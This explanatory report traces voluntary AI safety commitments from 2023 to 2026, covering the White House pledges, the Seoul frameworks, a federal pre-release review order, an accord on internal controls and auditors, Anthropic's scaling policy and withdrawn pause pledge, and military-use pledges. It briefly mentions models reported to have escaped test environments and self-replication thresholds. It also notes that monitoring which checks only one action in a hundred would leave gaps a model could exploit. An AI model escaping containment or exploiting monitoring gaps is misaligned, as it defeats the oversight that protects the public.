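### A promise that nobody can break

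The seventh commitment, for example, includes wording too vague to break. Companies "commit generally" to several aims, including "protecting children", but the text doesn't specify what they should protect children from, in which products, or how well.

Wang and colleagues decided to give the point for a constructive step that met a minimum standard, and not to take it away for conduct that worked against the commitment. Meta earned it by working with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, two organisations that combat child abuse, although the end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation. Encryption also keeps strangers from reading children's messages, so whether it should count for or against Meta is arguable, and the commitment contains nothing that would settle the question.

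A company could fund a children's charity and, in the same month, launch a chatbot that coaches teenagers in extreme dieting. It could truthfully claim to have taken a step towards protecting children, and critics could not point to any wording it had broken. It could have scored zero in the study by publishing nothing, as several companies did, but it could not have lost the point by launching the chatbot.

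If the company had instead promised that its chatbot would refuse such requests in at least 99% of an outside tester's trials, and that it would publish the result, a result of 95% would break the promise and the public could see that. This narrower promise would miss many ways of harming children. A company might reasonably prefer the vague promise for its flexibility, but it should not expect much credit for keeping it.

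Companies can also keep a loosely worded promise just by joining an organization. All 16 earned the point for taking part in an AI safety forum because they belonged to a consortium that a federal standards agency had set up. Only seven earned the point for taking part in a forum whose members share information about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, which they did through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models directly.

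### Seoul and the deadline for safety frameworks

In May 2024, at a summit that the British and South Korean governments hosted in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine had already signed the 2023 commitments in Washington. The newcomers included Elon Musk's xAI, Mistral of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, and Zhipu of China.

Each company's central promise was to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. In it, the company had to define the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, explain how it would stay below them, and say what it would do if it could not. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. Signatories also promised to be open about how they applied their frameworks, except where openness would increase the risk or reveal commercially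 sensitive information out of proportion to the public benefit.

A promise not to build a model is far stronger on paper than anything in the 2023 commitments. But the company judges whether its own model has reached the thresholds, and it can rewrite its framework, as Anthropic has done.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the Seoul summit. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and Naver published theirs in time for the Paris summit or close to it, but Mistral and Zhipu did not.

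xAI produced an eight-page draft for the Paris summit. The draft applied only to unspecified future models and did not explain how the company would choose and apply safeguards, which was one of the things it had promised in Seoul. xAI said that it would revise the document within three months. That date passed in May 2025 without a new version, and the company finally published its framework in August, about half a year after the Seoul deadline. In July, while the framework was still overdue, the US Defense Department gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million. Whatever the delay cost the company, it did not cost it the government's business.

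Critics could show that xAI was late just by checking the date, but most of the 2023 commitments could not be checked so easily. It was harder to challenge a document that arrived on time but contained little, because nobody had the power to reject it.

### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. Within days, people with free accounts could use the model. Google published a six-page card on 16 April and a fuller account of its safety testing at the end of that month.

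In August 2025 about 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. They asked the company to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, to set a timetable for publishing safety reports, and to name the government bodies and other outsiders who tested each model. Google replied that it was honouring its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through rigorous safety checks, including some by Britain's AI Security Institute and other outside testers. Google had earlier explained the missing model card by saying the March release was "experimental".

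The dispute is mainly about when a model counts as released. If an experimental version doesn't count, Google published its report before the release and did little wrong. That is hard to accept when anyone could use the experimental version. A safety report is meant to inform people about a model's dangers while they are exposed to them, and those dangers are the same whatever the company calls the release.

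But the lawmakers' case has a weakness too, because the Seoul commitments require openness about how a company applies its framework without setting a date for a report on each model. The 2023 commitments, which Google had also signed, give critics a better argument because they require a report for every significant public release within scope, but they don't state how soon either. A company can therefore publish weeks after the public has started using a model and still maintain that it has kept both promises. Google eventually published, and the pressure may have helped, but the letter could not force it to accept the lawmakers' definition of deployment.

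### Grades for the companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, grades developers in its AI Safety Index. The index is broader than the study by Wang and colleagues and does not test companies against a single text they all signed. For the December 2025 edition, the institute gathered evidence on 35 indicators from public documents and a questionnaire sent to the companies. A panel of outside experts then graded each company in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and plans for controlling AI that could threaten human survival.

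Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The experts gave a D to xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), and a D− to Alibaba. No company got better than a D for its plans to control the most dangerous future systems.

Google DeepMind objected that an earlier edition did not take account of all the company's safety work. As with the White House scores, graders can only use what they can see, though companies can add to this through the questionnaire. The grades also depend on the judgement of experts whom a campaigning organisation selected. Someone who thinks AI is nowhere near threatening human survival will give little weight to a company's D for lacking a plan to prevent such a threat.

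OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead on both the index and the White House scores. The two projects used different methods, so their agreement makes the ranking more believable, but it is not strong confirmation. Both rely heavily on what companies disclose, and a company that is good at writing safety documents will do well on both.

### The review framework of 2026

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to arrange for officials to examine powerful models before release. The agencies were to develop classified tests of how well a model could attack computer systems, and the director of the National Security Agency would use a secret threshold to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". The agencies were also to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether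 its model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help officials choose the "trusted partners" who would receive it early to strengthen their defences.

The order rules out using these powers to create compulsory licensing. Its other terms are also modest. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer two days and still comply. The period comes before the release to trusted partners, which may be earlier than the public release that press reports usually mention. The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon.

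In early August a White House official said the framework had been ready by the deadline. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, the White House would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials had gone through the text with a larger group, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, and had no plans to publish it. She wrote that it was unclear whether the text was final. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

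The government has a reasonable case for keeping the threshold secret, since it could reveal what the government knows about attacking and defending computers. Keeping the whole framework secret is harder to justify, because the order classifies the tests and the threshold but not the framework. On 9 September, 28 organisations made this argument to the president in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The signatories ranged from Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity, which rarely agree about regulation. They accepted that the government might need to withhold parts of the framework, but argued that if only the largest companies knew the text, smaller and open-source developers would be at a disadvantage and Congress would have to write laws without seeing it.

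The public also cannot tell whether a company has kept to secret terms. Officials may learn a great deal about a model, but this is review without accountability, as BBB National Programs uses those words.

The government could still put pressure on companies. Forlini reports that in June it effectively took two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market by placing them under export controls. It then worked with the company to improve security before the models became available again. A developer considering refusing a voluntary review knows that officials might restrict its models instead. The NRC gave INPO similar backing, but the NRC worked under a licensing law. Outsiders do not know the standard for reviewing AI models, so they would struggle to tell a justified intervention from an arbitrary one.

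### The accord on internal controls and auditors

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed incidents in which their models got out of test environments.

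The companies promised four layers of protection, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length:

- controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use, including whether they break into other systems;
- an internal team that checks that the controls work and sees that the company fixes any problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work;
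- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the auditors and the company's own teams, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it "may make sense" to turn the measures into law over time. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves". The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), said the accord appeared to be a turn away from the government scrutiny that Trump had ordered in June.

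The accord is more specific than the July 2023 commitments in one useful way. Companies had previously promised to let outsiders attack their models, but the 2023 commitments included no promise to let outsiders examine a company's own controls or to make a board committee responsible for fixing what they found.

However, the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. Suppose a developer sets up its monitoring to check one in every hundred actions its models take on the internet. If the system does that, an honest auditor can report that it works as intended, though a model could do a lot of damage in the other 99. The auditors of Responsible Care faced a similar limit, because they checked management systems rather than emissions.

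The accord also leaves open who may do the auditing. Avani Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that it does not define an auditor's qualifications, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped to design the controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that it missed the main dangers. Desai's company sells such audits and would gain from stricter rules on who may do them, but her objection is sound. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord does not establish a common auditor or a single method of testing. The signatories will work out the standards among themselves.

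### Since the accord

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy, with a report on the risks and opportunities of AI due within 120 days. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported in mid-October that the task force had adopted its charter.

The first deadlines for the companies came on 3 December, when officials met representatives of the signatories. According to a White House statement in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce how they would put their controls in place, all by 31 December 2026. They committed to having minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. By the same day, each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

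These dates are a real improvement, since the accord had none in September. But most of them are for creating teams and procedures, and a company could meet every one before an auditor had found or fixed anything. The order is also odd, because companies are to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards have to exist. An auditor could use that month to press for better standards or wait to see what the company decides to measure. The promise about the board committee is weak because companies only have to aim for a meeting, so a company could claim to have kept it even if the directors never met.

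### Wording, monitoring and consequences

| | What companies promised | Who can check | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 2023 | Eight broad commitments on testing, security, reporting and research | Outsiders, from whatever companies publish | No set penalty |
| Seoul, 2024 | A safety framework by February 2025, and no model whose risks exceed the company's own thresholds | Anyone, for the date; mainly the company, for the thresholds | No set penalty |
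| Washington, June 2026 | Nothing until a company chooses to take part; then early access for officials | Federal officials, under unpublished terms | No penalty in the order, though officials have other powers |
| Washington, September 2026 | Internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee | An auditor whom the company hires, and its own directors | No legal penalty |

The wording of the commitments has improved, though not steadily. In 2023 companies mostly promised to make an effort. In Seoul they promised to produce a document by a set date, which is still the easiest promise to check. The September 2026 accord is more demanding in content than a framework that a company writes for itself, but it had no deadlines for its first two months.

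Wang and colleagues had to work from public documents. Government reviewers can now examine a model before release, and an auditor may be able to see how a company supervises it, so both would learn things that can't be learned from a system card. But the public won't automatically learn what they find. None of the accord's four layers obliges a company to publish an auditor's findings, so a bad report might go no further than the board committee. If the directors ignored it, outsiders would find out only if the auditor or an employee was willing and free to tell them.

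The consequences of breaking a commitment have changed least. An auditor may expose a careless developer, but exposure deters developers only if it harms them. None of the texts provides for a fine, a suspension or even expulsion from the group. A precise promise may still be riskier to break than a vague one, because existing law on deceptive claims could apply to it. A regulator could prove that a company had falsely claimed to have hired an independent auditor, but would find it much harder to prove that a company had failed to commit "generally" to protecting children.

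## Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind them. This went considerably further than the White House commitments it had signed two months earlier. The company loosened the promise in stages and withdrew it in February 2026. According to Anthropic, the promise had not yet required it to stop training.

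### How the 2023 policy worked

Anthropic (2023) loosely modelled its Responsible Scaling Policy on the American government's biosafety rules, which require stricter precautions for more dangerous germs. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). An ASL-1 model, such as a chess program, posed no risk of catastrophe, by which the company meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2, the level for models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to be much use to an attacker. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help.

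Each level required two kinds of safeguard. Containment measures, mainly security against theft, had to be ready before Anthropic trained a model at that level. Deployment measures had to be ready before anyone used the model, including Anthropic's own staff. At ASL-3, for example, world-class experts had to have tried and failed to get the model to help cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic promised to pause training and investigate if a test suggested that a model was approaching ASL-3 and the containment measures were not ready. If the alarm was false, it could write better tests and continue. If the model was close to ASL-3, training could not resume until the measures were in place. If the model had already passed that level, the company would lock away its weights and consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

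Anthropic planned to test a model each time its effective compute grew fourfold, to avoid discovering a danger too late. Effective compute is roughly the computing power needed to reach the same ability without any improvement in training methods. The company aimed for the tests to give a warning at about one sixth of the effective compute of a dangerous model. For example, if a model would become dangerous at 60 units, the tests should give a warning from 10. A model that passes at 9 units would next be tested at 36, where it would fail, and the company would stop well before 60.

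This works only if the company can locate the one-sixth point. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish this margin and that its techniques could not predict it with confidence. It had also finished one round of tests three days late and left out some basic methods of drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic itself judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, but it deserves credit for reporting failures that outsiders had little chance of finding.

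### Why a conditional promise might bind a company

Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, describes the commitment to pause as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. The promise was easy to make because it was conditional. Even a company that was sceptical about the dangers could sign a similar one, since it would expect never to have to pause. The condition also defined what counted as dangerous before anyone had a finished model to sell. Once managers have spent a fortune on a model, they will find it easier to persuade themselves that it is safe.

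Anthropic (2026) later said it had hoped the policy would lead staff to treat safeguards as a requirement for launching a model, and so develop them faster. It also hoped rivals would adopt similar policies, in what it calls a "race to the top". If a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic hoped the evidence would help persuade other companies and governments to act. It hoped governments would be helping to put the most demanding safeguards in place by the time they were necessary.

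The first two hopes were at least partly fulfilled. Anthropic built filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the 2023 policy. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have done so, and note that laws in California, New York and the European Union built on the idea.

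But the promise depended only on Anthropic's own models, so it required the company to be careful even if its rivals rushed. In the game between two companies, a company that does this earns nothing. Anthropic had considered this problem in 2023. A footnote in the policy ruled out counting other companies' models when judging how much risk Anthropic's own added, because doing so could start a "race to the bottom". The policy did allow Anthropic to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that it threatened imminent catastrophe, but only in consultation with governments.

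### The revisions

Anthropic revised the policy three times before it dropped the pledge. The table shows a key clause from each revision, and from version 3.0, next to what it replaced.

| Version | Before | After | How near the models were |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Rivals' dangerous models do "not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose a catastrophic risk | If a rival passes a threshold without protection, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" | All Anthropic's models were still at ASL-2 |
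| 2.1, March 2025 | "We commit to define ASL-4 evaluations before we first train ASL-3 models" | Anthropic has "decided not to maintain" this commitment | Less than two months before the first model with ASL-3 safeguards |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security need not stop "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | It need not stop any sophisticated or state-compromised insider | Days before that model's release |
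| 3.0, February 2026 | A "public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards | For the safeguards the whole industry needs, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" | Two weeks after Anthropic said one threshold was becoming hard to rule out |

The most important change before 2026 was in a footnote to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). Under it, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the danger. The company had rejected almost the same reasoning thirteen months earlier. If it did lower its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate.

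The same version made a pause less likely in another way. If the ASL-3 safeguards were not ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could approve quicker temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. Anthropic would still pause training an equally capable or stronger model until its security was good enough, and would delete a model's weights if temporary measures could not protect them. These penalties were severe as written, but the company expected to need them rarely.

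In 2023 Anthropic promised to define each safety level before training a model at the level below it, so that it would always have a rule for what came next. Version 2.1 of its policy removed this promise shortly before it would have applied. Anthropic's stated reason was that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels. It added new thresholds for weapons and for AI research but never fully defined the ASL-4 safeguards.

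The change in version 2.2 was small and had a reasonable justification. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company was worried about many people getting weapons advice from an unguarded model. A trick that defeated the safeguards for everyone was more likely to cause this than a theft by one of the few employees capable of it. But the timing was awkward. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* appeared later that month, as news broke that Claude Opus 4 was the first model to trigger the ASL-3 protections. Evaluators had found that it might help novices build biological weapons. When a company relaxes a security standard days before it has to meet it, outsiders cannot tell whether the company found a flaw in the standard or had trouble complying.

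### What replaced the pledge

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep safeguards at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. But the requirement for a developer to make a strong argument that its most capable models will not cause a catastrophe is now mainly a recommendation to the industry.

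Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. It will treat a model as highly capable if the model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make the strong argument. It may stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
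- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make the strong argument, it will delay until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs.

Suppose that Anthropic and two rivals all have such models, and that one rival is careless. The first promise does not apply because Anthropic has no significant lead, and the second does not apply because the careless rival cannot make the strong argument. Anthropic may therefore go ahead, even though the danger is greatest in this situation. The company also expects a close race with at least one careless competitor. It promises to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard that a rival introduces at a similar or lower cost, but it does not promise to delay until it has done so.

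This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise in Seoul about models whose risks exceed its own thresholds. The company could satisfy the wording by raising the thresholds, but the promise would then do little to restrict it.

Two new kinds of document are supposed to make up for the loss of the pledge. The first, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, is a public list of safety goals that Anthropic will grade itself on. Anthropic says the goals are not "hard commitments", but that it will try not to lower one just because it cannot reach it. By April 2026, it had met two goals by launching some ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. Launching a project is an easy goal, and the company then replaced it with more detailed ones.

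Risk Reports are more substantial. Every three to six months, Anthropic has to assess the overall danger from all its public models, and from any internal ones that pose significant extra risks, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead. This includes saying when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if other companies' models make its own contribution look small. Williams and Freund report that no other frontier developer publishes its reasoning in such a structured way. They consider this a real gain, especially for internal models that the public would otherwise know little about.

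### Who reviews the reports

Anthropic's experts draft each Risk Report, and other staff criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether it is adequate, then send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that the company consults on changes to the policy. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that rivals already pose, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

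Version 3.0 required outside review only if a report covered a highly capable model and its public version left out so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. Even an extremely powerful model would therefore not have required an outside reviewer if its public report was fairly complete. Where review does apply, Anthropic chooses the reviewers, who must have no financial interest in the company. They see a nearly complete version of the report and may publish their criticisms as long as they protect confidential information. The company also said it would work towards wider review and was already running trials.

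Anthropic strengthened these arrangements in April 2026, when version 3.2 gave the trust the power to request an outside review and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. This change lets people outside management call for scrutiny that executives might prefer to avoid.

Ordinary staff may be an even better check. Those with regular security clearance can read the full reports, and all staff can anonymously report breaches of the policy. But once the policy no longer requires a pause, an employee who thinks a model is too dangerous to release may have no breach to report.

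### Anthropic's reasons and the replies

Anthropic gives three reasons for the change. First, the thresholds were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove that they could help someone make a weapon. Longer laboratory trials were also inconclusive, and more powerful models had appeared by the time the trials finished. Second, the American government had turned towards competitiveness and away from safety. Third, a company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements on its own. The research organisation RAND had judged that security able to withstand the most capable states was "currently not possible".

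All three rest on an argument about competition. Anthropic thinks that if a careful company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

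A hypothetical example shows both the appeal and the danger of this argument. Suppose one unprotected model creates a 5% chance of a catastrophic attack, and each further model adds half a percentage point. With five companies, the risk is 7%. If one company withdraws its model, the risk falls only to 6.5%, so each can truthfully say that pausing alone would achieve little. If all five withdraw their models, the risk falls to zero. A rule that lets each company consider only the risk it adds can therefore leave the total at 7%.

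Williams and Freund also argue that if crossing a threshold triggers a ruinous pause, a company has a reason to deny that its model has crossed it. They say a company without the pledge can admit the danger more freely. They were initially rather negative about version 3.0 but came to prefer its honesty to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept.

They still object that, without the pledge, Anthropic is more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use its example as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They also point out that the company could have committed to a minimum level of spending or staffing for its safety goals, or required the board to approve the release of its most capable models. It could do both without help from competitors. They argue that if only regulation can solve the problem of competition, Anthropic should be campaigning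 harder for it.

Williams and Freund are less troubled than some by the loss of the pledge because they think it was always conditional. That is a fair description of the 2024 version but not of the original, which had only the narrow emergency exception. For its first thirteen months, the policy did not release Anthropic from the pledge just because a competitor was careless.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is harsher. He thanks Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises, but maintains that the admission does not make up for breaking promises people had relied on. Breaking them, he argues, made it harder for others to trust the company and for AI companies and governments to coordinate.

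### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Like Anthropic, OpenAI has allowed for careless rivals. Its Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

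The last condition prevents two companies from repeatedly undercutting each other, but it still lets the company with the weakest safeguards set the level for the rest. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99% of attacks and a rival's stopped 60%, OpenAI could lower its own to 61% and still meet the condition. The only remaining check would be OpenAI's judgement about the overall risk, and the rival's release would make it easier to conclude that little further harm was possible.

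The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is looser. It recommends the safeguards to the industry as a whole and says that the company's own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt them too. It does not require any particular event to happen before the company can forgo them, and it does not require the company to stay ahead of the least careful company.

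As written, OpenAI's clause was the most demanding of the three. Anthropic's 2024 version could apply before a rival had passed a threshold, but it obliged the company to lobby for regulation. Version 3.0 is closer to Google DeepMind's approach, because Anthropic now starts from a lower level of protection and promises more only if it is clearly ahead or its rivals are careful too. All three companies decide for themselves whether their competitors' behaviour justifies the change.

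### Mrinank Sharma's resignation

On 9 February 2026, fifteen days before version 3.0 took effect, Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, announced his resignation in a public letter. He wrote that the world was in peril from AI, biological weapons and a whole series of connected crises. He said he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, both in himself and within the company, where people constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most.

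Many readers took this as a warning about Anthropic, but the letter supports that reading only in general terms. Sharma did not accuse the company of breaking its policy, releasing an unsafe model or misleading anyone, and he did not mention the coming revision. He said he was proud of his work there, including defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, and wanted to explore poetry.

The letter may lack detail because of a duty of confidentiality or because there was no particular misconduct to report. It is good evidence that a senior safety researcher felt commercial or other pressures at a company known for caution, but it cannot show whether those pressures led to version 3.0.

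### Did the promise fail, or was it a mistake?

The argument that the promise failed when it became hard to keep relies mostly on timing, because Anthropic removed a rule just as a model was approaching the threshold that would trigger it. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing it would have obliged the company to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of its models pursuing goals of their own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 abolished that threshold and kept only the more distant one, about doubling the pace of progress. Anthropic had, however, already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it had done some of the work the old rule would have required.

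The case that the promise was a mistake relies on what one company could achieve by pausing alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a leading company that slowed down alone ended up slightly worse off than if it had raced. Anthropic makes the broader claim that the public would be worse off too, which is much harder to establish. It depends on how far ahead the careful company is, whether its safety research needs the newest models, and whether a pause would frighten governments into acting, as Williams and Freund think it could have.

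Anthropic kept the safeguards it could sustain and dropped the ones it could not, as both accounts predict. It is more revealing that Anthropic already knew about the pressure of competition when it made the pledge. Askell and colleagues had described the problem in 2019, and in its 2023 policy Anthropic explicitly refused to treat rivals' recklessness as an excuse. Between 2023 and 2026 the company learned that its thresholds were hard to measure and that the US government would not help. Those are good reasons to rewrite the tests and abandon safeguards that nobody can build, but weaker reasons to give up every fixed sacrifice. The company could have promised a pause of limited length or adopted one of the less demanding commitments that Williams and Freund suggest.

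Anthropic's doubts about stopping alone may well be sincere and even correct, but the expected cost probably influenced when it acted on them and how far it went. Still, the company does not drop every expensive principle, since in the same month it refused to abandon its limits on military use in a dispute with the Pentagon. It had also followed the procedure for changing the policy that it announced in 2023, but that procedure let the company release itself from the promise.

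Anthropic had benefited from the promise in the meantime. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many of its recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. Anyone who joined because of the pledge to pause had no way to hold the company to it. Amodei also claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the short term, and sometimes does not.

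Anthropic is still interested in slowing down. In June 2026 it called for a way to slow or pause AI development across the industry, while repeating that unilateral slowdowns could backfire, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society struggles* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic's October roadmap set a date for proposing policies on the pace of development. The company had clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and in November it paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei still calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built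 safely. This commitment is also conditional, and it has no threshold, no test and no one outside the company to judge when the condition has been met.

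## Pledges on military use at Google and Anthropic

In February 2026, the same month Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause, it refused to give up two limits on how the American military could use its models, and the Pentagon blacklisted the company. Google had promised much more than Anthropic about military work, but it deleted the promise in 2025 and agreed in April 2026 to let the military use its models for any lawful purpose.

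### Google's promises, 2014 to 2025

DeepMind was an independent London laboratory until Google bought it in 2014. Its founders reportedly sold on condition that nobody would use their AI for weapons or other military purposes. They later tried to give DeepMind a separate legal structure with a semi-independent board, but Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, refused, which left the founders with little means of enforcing the condition.

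In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage as part of choosing targets. Thousands of employees signed a petition against the work and several resigned, which led Google not to renew the contract (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Google then published its AI Principles, with a section headed "Applications we will not pursue". It ruled out weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".

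The words "principal purpose" left room for a program that sorts satellite images for army planners, which might help them choose targets without that being its main purpose. Even so, the principles listed things Google would not do, and critics could check a contract against that list. Google also dropped its bid that year for a Pentagon contract worth $10 billion, a decision that Alex Turner, a former DeepMind researcher, attributes to the principles. If he is right, Google kept its promise at least once when doing so meant giving up a chance at a large contract.

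Google removed the 2018 list on 4 February 2025, in an announcement co-written by Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive. Google now says the benefits of its work must outweigh the potential risks and costs, according to LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise*. If an army wanted software that picks targets and fires without human approval, the list required Google to refuse, however useful the software might be. Managers can now accept such a request if they think the benefits are large enough, and outsiders would find it very hard to prove them wrong.

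Hassabis later told staff that the principles had not changed, by Turner's account, and argued that Google needed to work with governments so that democratic values would prevail. That is a serious reason for taking on military work, but the two texts still differ.

### What "any lawful" use permits

In January 2026 the Pentagon gave all its AI contractors 180 days to accept contracts that allowed any lawful use. Google accepted in April. Its agreement lets the military run Gemini, Google's main family of models, on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". It also states that the technology "is not intended for" and "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States or autonomous weapons without proper human supervision. Experts told Nolan that this wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon.

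A contract for "any lawful" use allows some uses that many people assume are illegal. Legal experts consider it lawful for American agencies to buy commercial data about people from brokers and analyse it with AI, even though this can amount to mass surveillance. If an analyst asked Gemini to combine purchased location records with social media posts and list everyone who attended a protest, the contract would allow it unless the department's lawyers found a law against it. The department also makes the first judgement about what is lawful. Turner's example was the American strikes on boats off Venezuela, which had killed more than 150 people by February and which the department considered legal.

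Turner reads the agreement as giving Google no veto over particular uses and committing it to change its safety filters when the government asks. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, similarly thinks Google has to remove any technical safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful. On these readings, if Gemini refused in the example above, Google would have to fix it.

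OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, and Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon did so too. Bullock thought OpenAI's contract appeared to include some guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance, which Google's lacks, but he warned that OpenAI had published only a small part of it and that other clauses might undo the guarantee. OpenAI also faced more public backlash. Customers boycotted ChatGPT, at least one senior employee resigned, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it.

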